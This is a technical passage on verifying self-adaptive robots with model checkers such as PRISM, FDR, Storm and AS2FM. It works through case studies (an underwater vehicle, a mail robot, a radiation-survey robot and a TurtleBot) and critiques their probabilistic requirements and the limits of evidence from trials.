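In one simulated failure, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on when sensor 3 slowed from 4 measurements per second to 1. The loop entered the new rate into its model, and PRISM evaluated 21 speeds for each of the 7 possible sets of active sensors, 147 configurations in total. The loop selected sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second, which the model predicted would give 21 accurate measurements per 10 metres. It also added the new results to the assurance case automatically. The prediction is an average, so the vehicle may still take fewer than 20 accurate measurements on a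 particular 10-metre stretch.

The loop has 2 seconds before the vehicle falls back to zero speed, which leaves less than 14 milliseconds to check each of the 147 configurations. With ten sensors, there would be 21,483 configurations and less than a tenth of a millisecond for each, and the model would also be larger. The vehicle would then presumably have to check only some of the configurations or stop more often.

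ActivFORMS runs the adaptation loop's timed automata directly on a virtual machine. During operation, it uses statistical model checking, which simulates the model many times to estimate how often a requirement holds. According to Baxter and colleagues, ActivFORMS selects adaptations to a required accuracy and confidence, and its developers validated it on an Internet of Things application. It also lets users change goals and verified models while the system runs.

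A standard bound shows what such accuracy costs. To keep the error of an estimated probability within ε, except with probability δ, it is enough to perform

`ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)`

simulations. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, this is 738 simulations, and for 1 percentage point it is 18,445. The number doesn't depend on how many states the model has, which makes the method attractive for large models. However, 738 simulations would miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs about 93% of the time.

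A robot has much less time to plan around obstacles. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attempt to plan overtaking manoeuvres for a simulated car with the model checker SPIN. The search took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and exchanging data caused a delay of about 3 seconds. Another team used Uppaal Stratego to plan paths for steerable needles, and each plan took between 0.04 and 6.99 seconds.

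Chandler and colleagues avoided most of this delay by building a tiny model checker into the program of a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi 3 computer. When the laser scanner detects an obstacle ahead, the program enters the positions of nearby obstacles into a model with just 15 states. The checker then tests the formula

`¬(safe U (safe ∧ horizon))`

where U means "until" and *horizon* means that the robot has a clear path ahead. The formula claims that no safe sequence of moves leads to such a path. The robot's builders hope that the claim is false, as with the reachability checks in FDR, because the counterexample is then a plan. It may be to turn left and drive on or, if both sides are blocked, to turn twice and drive back.

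The team set a deadline of 100 milliseconds, and the slowest plan took 21.62 milliseconds. The scanner delivers about five scans per second, so the robot can spend longer waiting for data than checking the model.

In 45 runs from inside a dead end, the robot had no collisions, while a version that planned only one step ahead had three in 45 runs. This difference alone is weak evidence, because if both versions were equally likely to collide, the simpler one would still have all three collisions about one time in eight. In a larger enclosure, where each version drove for two 5-minute periods, the robot had no collisions and the simpler version had six.

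The method's speed depends on strong simplifying assumptions: nothing else moves, the robot turns accurately enough and sensor noise stays within limits. Like the five robots modelled in Timed Rebeca, this robot isn't self-adaptive. A self-adaptive robot could use the same technique if it could reduce each new plan to an equally small model.

### Fitting verification into the planning cycle

How long a check may take depends on what the robot can safely do in the meantime. A moving robot in front of a wall may have 100 milliseconds, and the underwater vehicle has a limit of 2 seconds. The unscrewing robot can lift its screwdriver and wait a minute, although the refurbishing line will then process fewer laptops.

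The Isabelle proofs of deadlock freedom took 0.4 to 4 seconds, so they would fit easily into that minute but only sometimes into 2 seconds. The same is true of the divergence checks of small timed RoboChart models in FDR, which took up to 5 seconds. Some proofs about the other underwater vehicle's safety monitor took more than 20 minutes, which is too slow for any of these robots. Baxter and colleagues explain that the TurtleBot's builders gain some computing power by running the adaptation loop on a separate computer, but the robot then depends on a wireless connection.

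Average times are also a poor basis for a deadline. The robot needs a timer and has to treat an unfinished check as a rejection. With theorem proving, the robot would reject some good plans, because an automatic proof can fail even when the statement is true. A failed proof may also require people to make a repair, as it did for the TurtleBot's planner.

Most adaptations probably don't need a new proof. If the engineers proved that the robot's software can handle any of forty plans, the robot only has to check that the new plan is one of the forty, which takes almost no time. More generally, an old proof remains valid as long as its assumptions do, and the robot can check some of these itself:

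| What the proof assumes | Example of a change that breaks it | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan comes from a fixed set | The planner selects a torque outside the modelled range | Reject the plan |
| Shared variables satisfy an invariant | Another component sets the minimum rotation rate above the maximum | Block the update |
| The surroundings stay within limits | An obstacle moves faster than 0.2 metres per second | Brake early |
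| Planning takes a limited time | The planner needs 7 seconds instead of 2 | Stop waiting and use the fallback |
| The components and their connections stay the same | An update adds another adaptation loop | Refuse to start the new software until somebody has verified it |
| The requirement stays the same | A new product makes part of the factory floor off limits | Add a monitor for the new rule and request a new proof |

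A monitor that reads the TurtleBot's two rotation limits once per laser scan will probably miss a brief lapse between two writes, but the planner may read the limits at that moment and get stuck. It would be safer to check every update before it takes effect, or to require components to change both limits in a single step.

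## Probabilistic models, simulation and trials on robots

The timed planner from earlier misses its deadline of 5 tocks if the checker rejects two plans in a row. FDR reports the same violation whether the checker rejects half of all plans or one in a million. To find out how often the robot will be late, engineers have to add probabilities to the model. The result still describes only the model, so they have to run the robot to learn whether it behaves the same way.

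### Markov models and their queries

In a Markov model, each step has a probability that depends only on the current state. Suppose the checker accepts nine plans out of ten. Let x be the probability that the planner, starting in MAKE, ever gets a plan accepted, and let t be the average number of tocks this takes. An attempt takes 2 tocks, and a rejection puts the planner back where it started, so

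`x = 0.9 + 0.1·x`

`t = 2 + 0.1·t`

This gives x = 1 and t ≈ 2.2. The planner misses its deadline only if the first two plans both fail, so it meets the deadline with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. The endless run of rejections that FDR reports as a divergence in the untimed model has probability 0.

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM build every reachable state and solve equations like these for all of them. The query `P=? [F accepted]` returns the probability of eventually reaching acceptance. The reward query `R=? [F accepted]` returns the expected total of a number the modeller assigns to each step, such as its duration or energy use.

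Some choices, such as which configuration a managing system will select, have no sensible probability. A Markov decision process leaves these choices open, much like internal choice in CSP, and the model checker reports the lowest and highest results over all possible ways of making them. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe a shift in robotics towards using these models to generate a good strategy instead of checking a given one.

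The figure of 0.99 relies on the assumption that only the current state matters. A checker that has just rejected two plans for a damaged screw will probably reject the third as well. The modeller can add a state for damaged screws, but only if they anticipate this case.

Exhaustive methods also suffer from state explosion. Statistical model checking, which ActivFORMS uses during operation, avoids this by using simulated runs to estimate, within a chosen error, the probability that a property holds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that it works particularly well for models without nondeterministic choices. When a model has such choices, the simulator has to resolve them and may never try the worst option.

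### The mail robot's battery

The mail robot of Yan and colleagues carries mail between eight offices and recharges at a ninth location, Office 0. It either stays where it is or moves to an adjacent office, with equal probability for each option. From Office 3, for example, it stays, moves to Office 2 or moves to Office 5, each with probability 1/3. The battery starts at 20 units and every move uses one. The team set three requirements:

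- For each of the eight offices, the probability of running out of power there is below 0.5.
- The average number of moves before the battery runs out is greater than 8.
- At least one path exists on which the robot never gets stuck.

PRISM checked the first requirement separately for each of the eight offices, searching 643,972 states and 1,405,869 transitions each time. Each search took about 40 seconds and returned "true".

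Passing all eight checks doesn't show that the robot is unlikely to run flat. A robot that stops in Office 3 with an empty battery can't also stop in Office 5, so the eight probabilities add up to the overall chance of running flat away from the charger. If each were 0.125, all eight checks would pass comfortably, but the robot would be certain to run flat. The description of the model suggests that something like this may happen. On any trip, the robot might move back and forth between Offices 2 and 3 until the battery is empty. If it keeps moving at random, such a trip will eventually occur with probability 1.

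The other two requirements don't help much. A robot that starts with 20 units and uses one per move can't run out before its twentieth move, so an average above 8 is guaranteed. The third requirement needs only one lucky path, even if the robot gets stuck on practically all the others. A more useful requirement would limit the overall risk over a working period, for example

`P<0.001 [F≤200 (c = 0 ∧ p ≠ 0)]`

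where c is the charge, p is the position and 200 is the number of steps. Asking for the number itself with `P=?` would also be more informative than a verdict, since 0.49 and 0.0001 both count as "true" in the assurance case.

### The pipeline vehicle in ProFeat

Päßler, ter Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System*, applied these methods to adaptation itself. They modelled an underwater vehicle, based on the simulated one in *SUAVE* (2023), that searches for a pipeline on the seabed and then follows it. They used ProFeat, a tool that extends PRISM with features, which in this model are the parts of a configuration that the vehicle can switch on and off.

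The model has three altitude features (low, medium and high) and two task features (search and follow). A configuration has one of each, and following requires low altitude, which leaves four valid configurations. The managed system is a state machine whose transitions may require a particular active feature. The managing system is a controller that switches features according to water visibility. It may choose any altitude in clear water, low or medium in average water, and only low in murky water. ProFeat translates the features and both systems into one PRISM model, so a single run covers every configuration and every order of switching between them.

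At high altitude, the vehicle finds the pipeline in a given step with probability 0.59, keeps searching with probability 0.4 and has a thruster failure with probability 0.01. Lower down it sees less of the seabed, and seaweed is more likely to foul the thrusters. Each step represents one minute and normally uses one unit of energy, but a change of altitude uses two or four.

The team compared a 10-metre inspection in the murky North Sea with a 30-metre inspection in the clearer Caribbean. In both, the vehicle finishes with probability 1 whatever the managing system does. Päßler, ter Beek and colleagues, in *Feature-Oriented Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System*, repeated the analysis in 2025 with higher visibility thresholds for leaving low altitude. The expected totals were:

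| Mission | Energy, 2023 | Energy, 2025 | Minutes, 2023 | Minutes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea, 10 m | 24.8 to 44.4 | 24.8 to 31.5 | 23.7 to 32.4 | 23.9 to 27.2 |
| Caribbean, 30 m | 59.1 to 4,723 | 59.1 to 964 | 55.5 to 1,316 | 56.3 to 342 |

The lower figure in each cell is for the best possible managing system and the higher one is for the worst. The worst system keeps changing the vehicle's altitude, because the vehicle can't find the pipeline during a change. Clear water makes this easier by allowing more altitudes, which is why the worst-case figures are higher there. Raising the thresholds removed many of the opportunities to change altitude and cut the worst-case energy use to about a fifth of its previous value.

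Päßler and colleagues point out that no reasonable strategy would behave like this. The upper figure is still a guaranteed limit on the average for every managing system that obeys the visibility rules, including one that learns. But it is nearly useless for choosing a battery size, because even in the 2025 version it is 16 times the lower figure. A designer who has settled on a strategy should put that strategy into the model.

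The decision to launch should depend on the probability that the mission uses more energy than the battery holds, not on the average energy use. The 2023 paper suggests that using the expected energy ensures that the vehicle sets out only with sufficient battery, but a vehicle that carries exactly that much will run out on many missions.

For safety, the team counted thruster failures as unsafe states. Even under the worst strategy, the vehicle avoids them for the whole mission with probability 0.65 in the North Sea and 0.32 in the Caribbean. Once a thruster has failed, the probability that the vehicle recovers is above 0.95 within 5 steps and above 0.99 within 7. These last two figures follow largely from the printed part of the model, which gives the vehicle a 0.5 chance of recovering at each step (1 − 0.5⁵ is 0.97 and 1 − 0.5⁷ is 0.992). Both are wrong if real thrusters take longer to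 clear.

An uncertain input can be modelled as a range instead of a fixed value. The 2025 study used the model checker Storm with the probability of currents in the North Sea left as an unknown between 0.3 and 0.8. The lowest achievable energy stayed at 24.8, but the worst case ranged from 28 to 240. Results like this show which inputs need to be measured carefully. The analysis took less than two seconds for the North Sea and about 25 minutes for the longer Caribbean mission. Päßler and colleagues say that a more realistic analysis needs probabilities from real data and domain experts.

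Simulation complements this work because it tests one actual managing system. *SUAVE* runs the vehicle's ROS 2 software in a simulator and lets developers swap managing systems without changing the rest. In its comparison, a managing system that reasons about the vehicle's configuration did better than one that chose arbitrarily or none. When a vehicle failed to find the pipeline, the comparison used the time limit as its search time, so the averages probably make the weaker systems look better than they were. The simulator lacked a working perception system, which its developers listed as future work.

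### Sampling runs of a ROS 2 program

*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for checking complete ROS 2 systems, which are usually too large for an exhaustive search. The tool combines state machines for the ROS 2 nodes and the environment with the robot's behaviour tree, a tree of checks and actions that the robot evaluates repeatedly. Users write the state machines by hand, but the tool reads the behaviour tree from the file that the robot runs. It translates everything into a network of Markov decision processes for statistical model checking. By default, the team accepted an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence.

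The case study was an assembly robot that may drop a block while moving it. The model had 14 state machines. The robot had to complete the move or, if it aborted, start its recovery routine within a time limit. The checker estimated the probability of meeting this requirement at 0.499.

The team found the cause in the recorded runs. The tree checked for a fallen block only before the move began, so the robot did not detect a block that fell on the way. The team replaced one node of the tree with a version that keeps repeating the check, and the estimate rose to 1. Each check took less than a second on a laptop-class processor.

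The figure of 0.499 mostly reflects the model's assumption that the gripper drops the block half the time. The recorded runs were the valuable result because they exposed a fault, though an exhaustive yes-or-no check of a small enough model would also have found it. The estimate of 1 is weaker than a proof because its error of up to 0.01 allows for one failure in a hundred moves, which might mean several a day on a production line. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases.

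In return, the method scales well. The team compared it with BehaVerify, a tool that checks behaviour trees exhaustively, on a robot moving around a square grid. BehaVerify was faster on grids up to about 110 cells wide, but its running time grew exponentially with grid size, while the sampling method's grew linearly.

### One robot in FDR and PRISM

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of check on a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A component called the safety wrapper slows the robot down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops it at a critical level. The team also plans to keep an assurance case up to date throughout a robot's life, and has so far built the design stage of this plan.

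In FDR, the wrapper's RoboChart state machine had only 209 states. FDR confirmed that it is deterministic and deadlock-free, both with and without time. Another assertion requires every safe radiation reading to lead to full speed, every warning-level reading to slow speed and every critical reading to zero speed.

The team built a separate model for PRISM with assumed probabilities. Each move has a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone, and each new reading has an 8% chance of being a warning and a 2% chance of being critical. The mission takes four moves, so its probability of success can't exceed 0.99⁴, or about 0.96.

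The appendix prints the whole model, which makes it possible to check the formulas against it. One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into Caution mode:

`P≥1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)]`

Here rad = 1 means a warning reading and sw = 1 means Caution mode. The formula actually requires every mission, apart from a set with probability 0, to include a warning. With four readings, the chance of even one warning is at most 28%, so the formula is false however well the wrapper works. The sentence corresponds more closely to

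`P≥1 [G (rad = 1 → F sw ≥ 1)]`

which requires every warning to be followed by a change of mode.

The corrected formula is also false, because of a fault in the model. In PRISM, steps in different modules happen together only if they share a label. The navigator's moves and the wrapper's mode changes are unlabelled, so they happen one at a time, in random order. After a warning in Patrol mode, the robot is therefore as likely to drive to the next point as to slow down first. A safe reading at that point overwrites the warning, and the wrapper may never react to it. The same can happen after a critical reading.

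The FDR and PRISM results therefore describe robots that behave differently, since the RoboChart assertion rules out this behaviour. Generating both models from one diagram, as RoboTool does, would reduce the risk of such a mismatch. Rechecking the wrapper's basic rules in PRISM before trusting any probabilities would also help.

### The TurtleBot with a blocked lidar

All these models assume a certain sensor behaviour. Baxter and colleagues tested their adaptive TurtleBot 4 with its real lidar. The robot had to drive past obstacles to a goal while debris covered part of the sensor. Without adaptation, it would navigate by an incomplete or outdated map.

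The Analyse step averages the most recent scans to estimate the probability that something is blocking the view in each direction. It also classifies each direction as blocked or not. The Plan step then looks for the shortest sequence of spins that covers all the blocked directions.

The team first ran the software in Gazebo, a common robot simulator, with an extra program that imitated various blockages. They then ran it on the robot with real obstructions. In many scenarios with heavy blockage, the robot detected the problem, changed how it moved and navigated effectively, though more slowly. The paper doesn't report the number of runs, a success rate or a comparison with a robot that doesn't adapt, so it shows that the approach can work but not how reliably.

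Two faults appeared only on the hardware. Real lidar data are noisy, and brief gaps in the readings looked like small blockages, so the robot sometimes spun for no reason. Averaging over more scans would filter out more of this noise, but the robot would take longer to detect a real blockage.

The second fault was that the lidar driver departed from the ROS 2 specification, which made it hard to tell a blocked direction from one with nothing in range. A robot that mistakes open space for dirt wastes time spinning. The opposite mistake is worse, because the robot may treat a direction it can't see as free.

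Baxter and colleagues trace both faults to the simulated lidar, which did not reproduce these properties of the real one. They say that extra robot-specific checks on the incoming data can fix both without changing the generated code. No search of the RoboChart model would have found either fault, because the model leaves out how the sensor works. A few drives across a room, however, would probably have missed the deadlock that Isabelle found in this robot's planner when the minimum rotation rate was −1.

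### From RoboChart to running code

Between the verified diagram and the robot there is also a good deal of software. Baxter and colleagues translate the RoboChart model into AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, an industry standard for describing software together with the hardware that runs it. The translation follows fixed rules:

| RoboChart | AADL |
|---|---|
| Module or controller | System |
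| State machine | Process |
| State | Mode, plus a thread for what the software does in that state |
| Transition | Mode transition |
| Event | Port |
| Variable or type | Data |

An engineer then adds the hardware and assigns each process to a processor. The TurtleBot has a Raspberry Pi and a separate firmware processor, and an external computer runs the adaptation loop. AADL tools can check whether the processors and connections have enough capacity, which RoboChart does not cover.

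From the AADL model, a generator produces code skeletons and the code that connects the components. The rest of the TurtleBot's software came from several sources:

| Part of the software | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Order of the loop's steps and messages between them | The team's adaptive platform |
| Monitor and Execute, which only pass data on | The same platform |
| Logic of Analyse, Plan and Legitimate | Python written by hand in generated templates |
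| Data types for blocked directions and spin commands | Written by hand |
| The managed system's ability to spin on command | Written by hand |

RoboChart tools can also generate the components' logic, but the team had not yet connected that code to ROS 2, so the code that decides what the robot does was written by hand. If a proof leads to a correction of the planner's guards in RoboChart, a programmer still has to make the same correction in Python, and the Isabelle proof can't detect a mistake there.

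The generated parts can also lose a property. Baxter and colleagues intend the translation to preserve what they verified, but they describe it by correspondence rules and do not prove that the RoboChart and AADL models behave alike. AADL requires an event to trigger every change of mode, so the rules add events for RoboChart transitions that have none. If the software sends such an event late, the component stays in a state that the verified model would already have left.

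The model also simplifies communication. CSP events are instantaneous, but a message on the TurtleBot's wireless network can arrive late or, depending on the protocol, not at all. If the message *planRejected* is lost, Plan may wait forever for a reply that Legitimate has already sent, and the robot gets stuck even though its model is deadlock-free. The engineers could add a network component that may lose messages. They would then have to repeat the deadlock check on a model with more states.

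When the code keeps the structure of the model, an engineer investigating a robot's misbehavior can find the program component that corresponds to a given state machine and compare the two. Baxter and colleagues hope to use this correspondence to reason about changes to the code one component at a time.

### What a few trials can show

A single trial can refute an assumption, as the TurtleBot's lidar did. Trials are much worse at showing that a fault is rare. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

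`1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

If a robot completes 10 independent trials without failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is 26%. After 100 such trials the bound is 3%, and getting it below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the robot will work, and results from before a software change may no longer apply.

PRISM checked every sequence of moves in the model of the mail robot, which no number of trials could do. But if the real battery lost a quarter of its capacity in the cold, PRISM's result would not reflect the loss, while a short trial in a cold corridor would reveal it.

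Trials can also supply the models' probabilities, but only roughly. In the 2025 model of the pipeline vehicle, the chance of a new thruster failure is 3% at each step when the vehicle is following the pipeline and has had no recent failure. If an operator had estimated this figure from 3 failures in 100 steps, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.6% and 8.5%. Using only the 3% figure, PRISM would calculate a 73.74% chance of ten steps in a row without a failure, but the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 94% down to 41%.
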